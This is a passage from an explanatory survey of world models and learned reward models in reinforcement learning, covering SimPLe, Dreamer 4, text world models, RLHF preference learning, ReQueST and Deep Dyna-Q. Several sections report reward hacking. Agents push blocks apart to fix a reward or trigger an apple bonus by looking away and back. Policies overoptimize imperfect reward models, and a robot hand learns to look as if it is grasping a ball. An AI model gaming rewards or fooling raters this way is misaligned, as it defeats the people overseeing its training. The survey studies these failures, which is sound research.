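Several design details kept the model's errors from growing. SimPLe restarted rollouts from a randomly chosen recorded state every 50 steps, a form of branched rollout, and added the value function's estimate at the end of each rollout. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps slightly worse. In the submarine game Seaquest, rollouts of 1,000 steps without the random restarts gave much worse results. During training, SimPLe also replaced more and more of the model's real input frames with the model's own predictions, so that the model learned to continue from imperfect input.

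Another problem was that most of the screen is background, so a model can predict nearly every pixel correctly and still lose track of the ball in Pong. Kaiser and colleagues therefore stopped training the model on a pixel once it gave the correct colour a probability of 97%, which left its capacity for small moving objects.

The model also needed a source of randomness. In Kung Fu Master, the screen always looks the same after the player has beaten a group of opponents, so it doesn't show who will come next. A model that makes a single fixed prediction tends to draw a blur of all the possibilities, like the booking model that always predicted eight o'clock. With a source of randomness, the model drew a sharp image of one possible group.

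Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a strong method that learns without a world model. On more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. But they had tuned Rainbow for a million steps. When two later studies tuned it for small amounts of data, each method was better on 13 games. The original comparison therefore greatly overstated how much real experience SimPLe's world model saved.

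The benefit also depended on the amount of real data. SimPLe did poorly with 20,000 real steps and almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000, but a method without a model had caught up by 500,000. Results varied considerably between runs of the same game. The choice of games was slightly favourable, since Kaiser and colleagues kept only those where SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps. SimPLe also required a lot of computation to save real steps, much of it for generating frames.

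### Practising on compressed predictions

An agent can learn directly from the compressed codes, without full images, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did. The Dreamer agents combine this idea with a learned value function, a method often called latent imagination. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the fourth version of Dreamer.

Training starts from a recorded observation, which an encoder compresses into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the situation. The policy, or actor, chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state. The actor then chooses another action based on that prediction, and the process repeats for a number of steps without producing any images. Another part of the network predicts the reward at each step, and the critic, or value function, estimates the return, which is how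 much reward will follow. Training then updates the critic to estimate the return more accurately, and makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated.

The better estimate is the λ-return. In its usual form it is

R_t = r_t + γc_t [ (1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1} ].

Here r_t is the predicted reward and v_{t+1} is the critic's value for the next state. The factor c_t is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends. Hafner and colleagues print v_t inside the brackets, but the usual formula uses v_{t+1} because r_t is the reward for moving to the next state. No rewards are predicted beyond the last imagined state, so R equals the critic's value there.

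For example, suppose a booking assistant imagines three messages, each with a reward of −1, with γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5. The critic values the states that follow them at 8, 10 and 14, and the conversation does not end. The calculation runs backwards from the last state:

R₄ = 14

R₃ = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 14) = 11.6

R₂ = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 11.6) = 8.72

R₁ = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8.72) ≈ 6.52

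If the critic valued the first state at 4, the first message did about 2.5 points better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to send it.

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the imagined sequence. At λ = 0, the target for the first state is 6.2, the same one-step target as in Dyna. At λ = 1, it is about 7.5, because it includes all three imagined rewards and uses the critic's estimate only at the end. If the world model went wrong on the third message, and the last state should have had a value of 4 instead of 14, the target for the first state is about 7.3 points too high with λ = 1, but only 1.8 points too high with λ = 0.5. A lower λ reduces the effect of errors late in a rollout, but makes the agent depend more on the critic's own errors.

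### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

To find a diamond in the game Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, build better and better tools, and dig down to where diamonds are. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Earlier agents learned to do this by practising in the game. Dreamer 3 needed about 1,400 hours of play, with a simplified way of crafting items. OpenAI's VPT used 194,000 hours of play, after learning from 270,000 hours of web videos. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, without playing the game during training.

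In the first phase of training, Dreamer 4 learns the world model. One network compresses the video frames, and a second learns to remove noise added to the compressed frames, using the past frames and the player's actions. The second network can then generate a new frame from pure noise in four passes, whereas similar models typically need 64 or more. Hafner and colleagues found that the usual training method left fine-grained errors that built up from frame to frame, and they reduced this problem by having the network predict the clean frame directly. They also add slight noise to the past frames during generation, so that small flaws in earlier predictions matter less.

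The second phase adds a policy and a reward model for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The policy learns by behavioural cloning from the human players, and the reward model learns from the game's record of the items they obtained. Half of the recordings in this phase show a player completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues keep these out of the world model's training because they would make its predictions too optimistic. They also hide the current task from the world model. Otherwise it might learn that a player who is looking for a diamond tends to find one, and generate the diamond whatever the agent did.

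In the third phase, the agent practises in imagination, on world-model rollouts that each start from a recorded moment. The world model stays fixed, and only the policy and the critic change. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned human behaviour. This limits the policy shift, which contributes most of the error term in Janner and colleagues' bound.

Hafner and colleagues tested the resulting agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. They compared it with three policies that learned only by cloning. One started from scratch, one from Gemma 3, a general model of images and language, and one from Dreamer 4's own world model. The figures are the percentages of games in which the agent obtained each item.

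| Policy | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| After practice in imagination | 99.1 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

This result is famous for the diamond, but the agent obtained one in only seven of 1,000 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe results are much stronger evidence that practice in the model helps, since the success rate rose from 16.9% to 29.0%. Successful agents also obtained the pickaxe sooner, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. Practice made no difference for the easy items, which the cloned policy already obtained nearly every time.

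More than half of the improvement over plain cloning came before any practice in imagination. For the iron pickaxe, starting from the world model instead of from scratch added about 16 percentage points, and practice added another 12. As in the car racing task, a network that had learned to predict the game gave the policy a better description of its situation. During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond, so it had to carry out each step but did not have to work out the route itself.

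Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In the best earlier model they tested, the player completed 5, and the model tended to add large structures that the player had not built.

They also write that the model is far from a full clone of the game. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, so if a player turns away from a tunnel for longer than that, the model has no record from which to reproduce it. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change into something else, which is a problem because progress in the game depends on having the right materials. Starting rollouts from recorded moments limits the effect of these errors, because the agent can practise with an iron pickaxe without the model having to keep track of how it was made.

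Suitable recordings may be easier to collect than they seem, because the world model may not need the players' actions for all 2,541 hours of video. Hafner and colleagues trained other versions of the model on all the video but included the actions for only part of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model achieved 85% of the possible gain on one measure of the accuracy of predicted images and all of it on another. It had evidently learned most of what it knew about the game from the video, and needed the actions only to connect the controls to their effects. Hafner and colleagues did not report how well an agent trained in this version of the model would play.

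### Web pages and tool results as predicted text

Agents built on language models mostly deal with text, such as web pages, program output and replies from booking systems. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey models of these environments, which they call text world models. A text world model takes the current state and an action, and generates the next state as text. For example, if the agent clicks on "Friday" on a restaurant's website, the model generates the page showing Friday's free tables. The definition also covers generating a user's reply to a message.

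The most direct way to build such a model is to fine-tune a language model on recorded triples of state, action and next state. For short observations, the model can predict the whole next state. A web page may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but a click changes only a few elements, so many models for the web predict only the change. DynaWeb generates a description of the change and applies it to the old page, which produces a new page the agent can act on. Li and colleagues report that in experiments with another system, WebDreamer, such descriptions were about as useful as full pages for comparing actions a short way ahead, but got worse fastest when the agent planned further.

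The recordings can come from the real environment or from another language model. WebWorld uses 1.06 million sequences collected from the real web. Simia starts from a handful of examples and has a language model simulate the user, the agent and the environment, which produced more than 90,000 invented transitions. Invented transitions are inexpensive to produce, but they can only reflect what the language model has already learned about how such software behaves. For example, a restaurant's booking system may refuse a party of nine for reasons that no general model could predict.

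Word2World covered five text environments, with 40,000 to 70,000 recorded runs in each. Single-step predictions were about 99% accurate in highly structured environments such as the household game ALFWorld. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 74% of 30-step rollouts will contain no error. The share may be lower during training, because the recorded runs came from GPT-4o, a capable language model, and an agent that is still learning will try actions that a capable one rarely takes.

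Accuracy of this kind is also only an indirect measure of how useful a model is for training. Li and colleagues assess it separately from whether the model improves an agent's performance. The Doom experiment shows how much the two can differ, since at the lowest temperature the copy followed the likeliest course of events at every step and produced a useless policy. A predicted shop where every payment succeeds would likewise be right most of the time, but an agent trained in it would not have learned how to handle a refused card. Ha and Schmidhuber used the informative test, in which the agent trains on predictions and then has to succeed in the original environment.

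A language model can also write a program that simulates the environment and serves as the world model. The program gives consistent results, and anyone can inspect its rules. This works where the environment follows exact rules, as card games and software do. An agent might also be able to read the rules instead of practising in the simulation.

### Reading the environment instead of practising in it

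In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this question on 16 tasks, including battles in the strategy game StarCraft, grid mazes, and simulated landing and walking. They gave each environment's source code to Codex, a coding agent running on the language model GPT-6 Astra, and Codex wrote a program to perform the task. It could test and revise the program in the environment for up to 1,600 episodes. The finished program ran without the language model and received only the observations that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would get.

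The programs consist of readable rules. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range fighter retreats when an enemy close-combat fighter comes within 2.8 map units, and resumes shooting once it is safe. These programs beat reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of the 16 tasks, and usually needed far fewer real steps. In a maze with a locked door, Codex reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps, while Dreamer 3 needed 400,000. The saving was small for a two-legged walking robot, at about 530,000 steps compared with 633,000 for PPO, a standard method, and the robot eventually walked better with Dreamer 3.

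The advantage came mainly from the coding agent, not from access to the source code. In a control experiment where Codex had only a description of the task, its programs still beat the same methods on 15 of the 16 tasks. Access to the code improved the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three, mostly by small amounts, and made no difference on five. All the tasks are well-known public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned about their rules, or even about good strategies, from its training data.

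The source code helped most where experience was least informative. In one experiment, Codex had to write a controller for a robot in a simulated kitchen from fixed recordings, few of which showed all four chores completed. The average score was 40.9 without the code and 96.2 with it. The code specified exactly when each chore counted as done, so Codex could work out what the recorded movements had achieved. On other tasks with fixed recordings, the programs scored lower than the best learning method, averaging 59.9 against 80.6 on simulated running and hopping and 17.4 against 34.8 on tasks for a robot hand.

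The programs also depended on details of the task. Those written for a maze with a view of 7 by 7 squares almost always failed when the view shrank to 5 by 5. One revision, without new trials, brought success back to nearly 100%. In StarCraft, a program written for eight soldiers against nine could not run with 27 against 30. After a revision, it ran but never won.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning need not be the default when the environment's code is available, and that it remains useful for complex control. That condition matters for digital twins because the code Codex read was the real environment, so it contained no modelling errors. An engineer's twin of a machine is also readable, but it only approximates the machine, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such discrepancies could make the resulting policies unreliable. A program based on a wrong rule will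 reproduce the error, just as a trained policy exploits a wrong prediction. A world model like Dreamer 4's has no rules to read, since it consists of two billion learned parameters.

### No person in the environment

No agent in these experiments interacted with a person during training or testing, although contractors recorded the Minecraft games and a human player tried out the world model. The monsters in Doom do not change their habits in response to an agent, whereas customers may.

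Experimenters could also repeat real trials as often as they liked. Ha and Schmidhuber used 500 real games to compare five temperatures. The same comparison for a restaurant's assistant would take 500 conversations with customers, and in 200 of them the assistant would do no better than one that replied at random.

Each game also came with a built-in score, whereas a conversation has no counter for the customer's satisfaction.

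## Experiments that replace human judgement with a learned model

A reward model can score far more behaviour than people could, but it first has to learn from their judgements. People can give these judgements by picking the better of two pieces of behaviour, which is easier to do consistently than marking each one out of ten.

### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long. The viewer chose a clip, declared a tie or declined to compare. A neural network then learned to give every moment of behaviour a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted choice is

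P(viewer prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving a scale from pairwise choices. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose a restaurant manager compares two booking conversations that the reward model currently scores 2.0 and 1.0. The formula predicts a 73% chance that the manager prefers the first. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the manager's actual choice. If the manager picks the first conversation, the loss is 0.31, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the manager picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other nearly three times as hard.

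People's choices determine only the differences between scores, because scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before the agent used them. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a viewer can press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better.

### A few hundred comparisons

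The agent then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's scores as its reward. People judged less than 1% of its experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent nearly matched one trained on the true reward, using 700 human comparisons per task. It had mixed results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, it never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

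The method also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for these behaviours and for two of the eight robot tasks. Each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single training run.

Most human comparisons took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so reducing the human labour further would have saved little money. Conversations take longer to judge. At four seconds each, 5,500 comparisons take about six hours, but if reading two booking conversations took two minutes, the same number of comparisons would take more than 180 hours.

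### Labels for behaviour that never happened

In these experiments, people could judge a behavior only after the agent had tried it, so a car would have to leave the road before a person could label that as bad. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by combining a reward model with a world model, a method they called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization").

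A world model is trained on recordings of the environment and then generates imagined trajectories. A user labels each step in these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction becomes the reward model. In one navigation task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that is 80% likely to be good and 20% likely to be unsafe therefore scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent avoids it. The cycle of imagining and labelling repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent starts to act only after that, using both models to plan.

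Most random trajectories would teach the reward model little, so ReQueST searches for useful ones by four criteria:

- high uncertainty, where the four networks disagree most and a label is likely to change the reward model
- high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates before an agent can exploit it
- low predicted reward, which adds dangerous states that ordinary recordings rarely contain
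- novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories already labelled, which helps early on, when disagreement between the networks is still a poor guide.

For each criterion J, the method looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model. With λ at zero, the search can produce sequences that could never happen and that a person may be unable to interpret. A large λ keeps them realistic but rules out some informative ones. In a car racing game, fully realistic trajectories worked best.

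The navigation task shows how the second criterion works. A point had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. After training on a few initial demonstrations, the reward model wrongly rated everything above and to the right of the goal as good too. The search for high predicted reward led to that region, and the error disappeared once the user labelled it neutral.

The point started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. Reward models trained on real trajectories had no examples of the trap. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

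We can conclude little about ReQueST in general from that contrast, since Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a check that the method worked. They wrote its world model by hand, and the method could ask about any position on the map. When the test began from the same place as training, labels on real trajectories worked as well or better. The racing game is stronger evidence because its world model was learned, and ReQueST did better even with the same starting conditions in training and test. This was largely because the real trajectories seldom left the road. But the "user" in every experiment was a program that knew the true reward.

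### Apples, cliffs and human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later replaced that program with human contractors. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena in first-person view and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version it could fall off the edge, which counted as unsafe.

Twenty contractors, instructed to stay safe, spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas, and the world model learned from their recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging imagined clips by drawing a curve under each video. The curve was high when the agent was close to an apple and at its minimum when the agent was too close to the edge. The first 500 curves covered random imagined behaviour. Another 200 covered clips chosen for very high or very low predicted reward, so this test used only two of the four criteria for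 choosing clips.

Rahtz and colleagues compared the agent with four others:

| Agent | Result in the arena with an edge |
|---|---|
| ReQueST with drawn curves | about 2 of 3 apples |
| ReQueST without the recordings that contained falls | no significant change in safety |
| ReQueST with good, unsafe and neutral labels | barely 1 apple |
| R2D2, a standard method given the true reward | all 3 apples, after more than 900 falls in training |
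| Random movement | about 1 apple, with a fall in about half of the episodes |

Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2. Contractors caused all of the ReQueST falls by accident while recording. The agent could learn to avoid the edge without any recorded falls because contractors had marked being near it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning signs. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

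In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks set the reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST, whose reward came from the contractor's curves, was the only method that could do the task.

ReQueST's agent still found an exploit. Rahtz and colleagues had added a bonus for eating an apple, which a short program awarded whenever the predicted reward rose to a high value and then dropped sharply. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning away and looking back.

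The method was better at preventing falls than at saving human time, since people spent sixteen times as long exploring as judging. Real trials were still needed, because the world model could not stay coherent for a whole episode and so could not be used to test whether the finished agent was safe. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by testing the agent in the "real" environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible outside a simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber had chosen the temperature in the same way.

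### Optimising too hard

A policy can exploit a reward model much as it exploits a world model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The untrained policy gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2%, for an average quality of 0.74. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but scores the worst one highest. A little optimisation raises the average, because the first reply becomes more likely relative to the second. With enough optimisation, the policy gives only the worst reply, and the average falls to 0.4.

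In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score.

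They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the original. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when the policy wrote n replies and the reward model picked the best, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a score of 0 is the original policy's average. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 replies gives the highest gold score, 1.0. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although the reward model rates those picks higher. Gao and colleagues had chosen the first formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

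Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the policy will learn to write answers that are far too long. Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline, because under the simple assumptions they analyse, independent noise wastes part of the optimisation but the true score keeps rising. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of the apparent gain is real.

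Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted choices hardly better than chance, whereas 700 had been enough for the simulated robots. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the number of labels affects the results, so a developer cannot use their formulas to work out how many to buy.

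The pattern still appears in models newer than those of 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for a judge that scores answers against a list of criteria, which is now a common kind of reward for training assistants. On a separate set of medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

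However, an imperfect judge does not always cause a decline. A judge that overrates every answer equally does no harm, just like a simulator with the same bias for every policy. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the harm depends on how the judge's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### Refreshing the judge

Christiano and colleagues had already tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies, because the early clips had shown only part of what mattered. Their normal method corrected such gaps by having people compare new clips as the policy changed.

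Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

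Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 instructions each time. The reward models became harder to exploit, but for most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original version each round also helped, because policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

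As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the labels, so these results do not reflect differences between simulated and human ratings, or mistakes in the human ratings themselves. As an example of such mistakes, Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. New labels do not correct this kind of error if the people giving them are fooled in the same way.

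## Experiments with agents that carry a model of their user

A reward model stands in for a person's judgement, but an agent that talks to people also needs someone to practise with. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018), from Microsoft Research and two universities, adapted Sutton's Dyna loop so that an agent could learn a model of its users from its own conversations with them.

At the time, researchers commonly built a user simulator and trained the agent against it. Peng and colleagues objected that such an agent picks up the biases in the simulator's design, and that there was no accepted way to measure a simulator's quality. Their method still trains the agent with real users but aims to need fewer of them.

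### How Deep Dyna-Q works

The task was booking cinema tickets. Each user has a goal made up of constraints, such as the film and the number of tickets, and requests, such as the theatre and the starting time. The agent and the user exchange dialogue acts, which are messages reduced to a type and some details. For example, request(theater; moviename=batman) stands for "which theater will show batman?" Separate modules translate between acts and English. The training data consisted of 280 conversations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled by hand with 11 types of act and 16 kinds of detail. The conversations averaged about 11 turns.

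The agent's policy relies on a neural network, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from choosing act a in state s. The agent usually chooses the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and Q′ is an older copy of the network, which changes only at intervals so that the target stays steady. Without planning, this is a standard method called a deep Q-network, or DQN. A successful booking earns 80 points, a failure costs 40, and each of the agent's turns costs 1.

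The user model is a second small network. It takes the state and the agent's last act, turns them into a list of numbers h, and computes three predictions from h with learned weights W and b:

- the reward, r = W_r h + b_r
- the user's next act, aᵘ = softmax(W_a h + b_a), which gives a probability for every possible act
- the end of the conversation, t = sigmoid(W_t h + b_t), which gives the probability that it stops here.

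The same network therefore replaces both the user's behaviour and the user's verdict on the booking. One round of training, called an epoch, has three stages:

1. A user holds one real conversation with the agent. The agent stores every step, then updates its policy on 16 steps drawn at random from the stored real conversations.
2. The user model trains on another random sample of real steps.
3. In the planning stage, the program draws a user goal at random and generates the user's first message from it. The agent then talks to the user model for up to 40 turns, stores the steps separately and updates its policy on a sample of simulated steps. It repeats this K times.

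The goal supplies the first message but is not an input to the user model, so a simulated user's later answers can contradict parts of the goal that the user has not yet mentioned.

### Results with a program as the user

In the main experiments, the "real" user was also a program, a publicly available simulator that pursued goals taken from the recorded conversations. Peng and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it in 2,000 conversations per run. The table below shows the percentage of successful bookings. Each epoch contains one "real" conversation, except in the last row, where each contains ten.

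| Agent | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 43 | 53 | 65 |
| 5 planning steps | 61 | 71 | 74 |
| 10 planning steps | 66 | 77 | 78 |
| 10 planning steps, user model never updated | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| No planning, ten times as many real conversations | 79 | 83 | 84 |

The agent with 10 planning steps reached a success rate of 50% after 50 real conversations, whereas the agent without planning took about 180. In the table, the planning agent did about as well with 100 real conversations and 1,000 simulated ones as the other agent did with 300 real ones, so about five simulated conversations replaced one real one. The ratio was similar at a higher level of skill, where 300 real conversations and up to 3,000 simulated ones nearly matched 1,000 real ones.

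These figures exclude the 100 conversations held by a simple rule-based agent that every agent received before training, and the 280 recordings the user model had already learned from. The planning agent also updated its policy 11 times per epoch, compared with once for the agent without planning, so the extra updates could explain some of its advantage. Peng and colleagues report that more updates per epoch improved all the agents, but the agents with planning still performed better.

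Pretraining the user model on the recordings mainly helped early in training. When the user model started with random weights, the agent with 10 planning steps succeeded 61% of the time at epoch 100, compared with 66% with pretraining. By epoch 300, the difference had shrunk to two percentage points.

Updating the user model mattered much more. With a frozen model, planning still helped at epoch 100, when the agent had little real experience, but by epoch 300 the agent did no better than one that had never planned. This fits the weighting example, in which a biased simulator should get less weight as real data accumulate. With 5 planning steps, the frozen model hurt performance less, and the agent reached 69%.

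However, the experiment probably exaggerates how much updating the model would help with human users. The frozen model had learned from conversations between people, but Peng and colleagues tested it only with a program as the user it had to imitate. The model therefore also had to learn the program's habits through updating, which would not be necessary in the same way with human users.

### Training with live people

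Peng and colleagues then trained five agents in conversation with volunteers from Microsoft Research. Each participant received a goal from the recorded conversations, talked to a randomly chosen agent and reported whether it had booked the right tickets. If the participant gave up, the conversation counted as a failure. Each agent had two training runs of 150 conversations each, for a total of 1,500 across the experiment.

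After 150 conversations, the success rate was 41% without planning, 56% with 5 planning steps and 64% with 10. The differences were larger after 100 conversations, when the three rates were 0%, 46% and 56%. At that stage, the agent without planning still asked for details in a fixed order. In one conversation, a participant kept asking which theatres were available, and the agent kept asking which theatre they would like, until the participant gave up.

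The results table also has a column for epoch 200, where the agent with 10 planning steps reaches 73%. According to the caption, all three columns come from the experiment with people, but those runs ended after 150 conversations. Peng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the results at epochs 100 and 150 are safer to use.

This experiment is the best evidence for Deep Dyna-Q because people provided the agent's experience during training, but it is small. According to the caption, every difference between agents is statistically significant, but the paper does not give the number of conversations behind each percentage, and two runs give little indication of how much results vary. The participants were also acting out a goal they had been given, so they had no reason to change their minds about the film, though they could be impatient with the agent.

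### Two repetitions with worse results

Two follow-up papers, which share several authors with the original, tested Deep Dyna-Q again with a program as the user. In both, heavy planning eventually damaged the policy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q*, reported these percentages of successful bookings:

| Agent | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
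| No planning | 29 | 67 | 77 |
| Deep Dyna-Q, K = 5 | 62 | 77 | 75 |
| Deep Dyna-Q, K = 10 | 68 | 60 | 37 |
| Deep Dyna-Q, K = 20 | 33 | 45 | 38 |

The agent with K = 10 was better than the one without planning at epoch 100 and far worse at epoch 300. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, found a milder decline for K = 10, from 57% to 48%. When they froze the user model, the success rate fell from 35% at epoch 100 to 0% at epoch 300. This supports the original finding about updating, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper describes the user model as pre-trained on human conversations and also says that all the networks started with random weights. If the frozen model had random weights, it would have contained no information about users.

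K = 10 means ten simulated conversations for each real one in the paper by Peng and colleagues, but nine in the follow-up papers by Wu and colleagues and by Su and colleagues. This difference is far too small to explain the decline.

A more likely cause is that Wu and colleagues ran Deep Dyna-Q without a rule of thumb that Peng and colleagues used but left out of their published algorithm. Peng's group had noticed that poor simulated conversations do little harm early in training but more once the agent is good, so they reduced K later in training, for example after epoch 150. As Su and colleagues point out, under this rule all the agents finish training with few planning steps, so the original 78% does not show that ten steps are safe throughout training.

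The experiments also stored different amounts of simulated experience. Peng and colleagues kept up to 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated steps. Wu and colleagues kept 2,000 real steps and 2,000 × K simulated ones, or 20,000 for K = 10. If a conversation contributes about ten steps, the smaller store replaces its contents roughly every 50 epochs, and the larger one takes more than 200. The agent in the repetition may therefore have kept learning from conversations generated by a much earlier and worse user model. Neither follow-up paper tested this explanation. The discount factor, the size of the user model and the number of warm-up conversations also changed.

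The repetitions also used much less precise tests. Wu and colleagues averaged three training runs with 50 test conversations each, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points from test sampling alone, compared with about 1 point for Peng and colleagues' 10,000 test conversations. The fall from 68% to 37% is too large to be explained by test sampling, but with only three runs, a success rate of zero in one run could account for 23 of the 31 points.

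In all three papers, planning with K = 5 or K = 10 helps when the agent has held only about 100 real conversations, but the later results differ. At epoch 300, the two follow-up papers show no clear difference between K = 5 and no planning (75% against 77% in one, 81% against 79% in the other). Their agents without planning also did much better than the original one, which had reached only 65%, so planning had less left to improve. Ordinary Deep Dyna-Q shows a lasting benefit only in the original experiments, where Peng and colleagues reduced K by hand.

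### Filtering out unconvincing conversations

Su and colleagues tried to replace the hand-made rule with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and another learns to detect them. Their method adds two steps to each epoch.

First, the discriminator D reads whole conversations and gives each one a probability of being real. Training maximises

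average of log D(x) over real conversations + average of log(1 − D(x)) over simulated conversations,

which rewards high probabilities for real conversations and low ones for simulated ones. The discriminator keeps training as the user model improves, so the standard rises over time.

Then, during planning, the agent generates conversations with the user model as before, but learns only from those that score between 0.45 and 0.55. A score near 0.5 means that the discriminator cannot distinguish the conversation from a real one. The program keeps generating conversations until enough of them fall within this range. In principle, it could run forever with a bad user model, but Su and colleagues report that this never happened.

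| Agent | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 45 | 70 | 79 |
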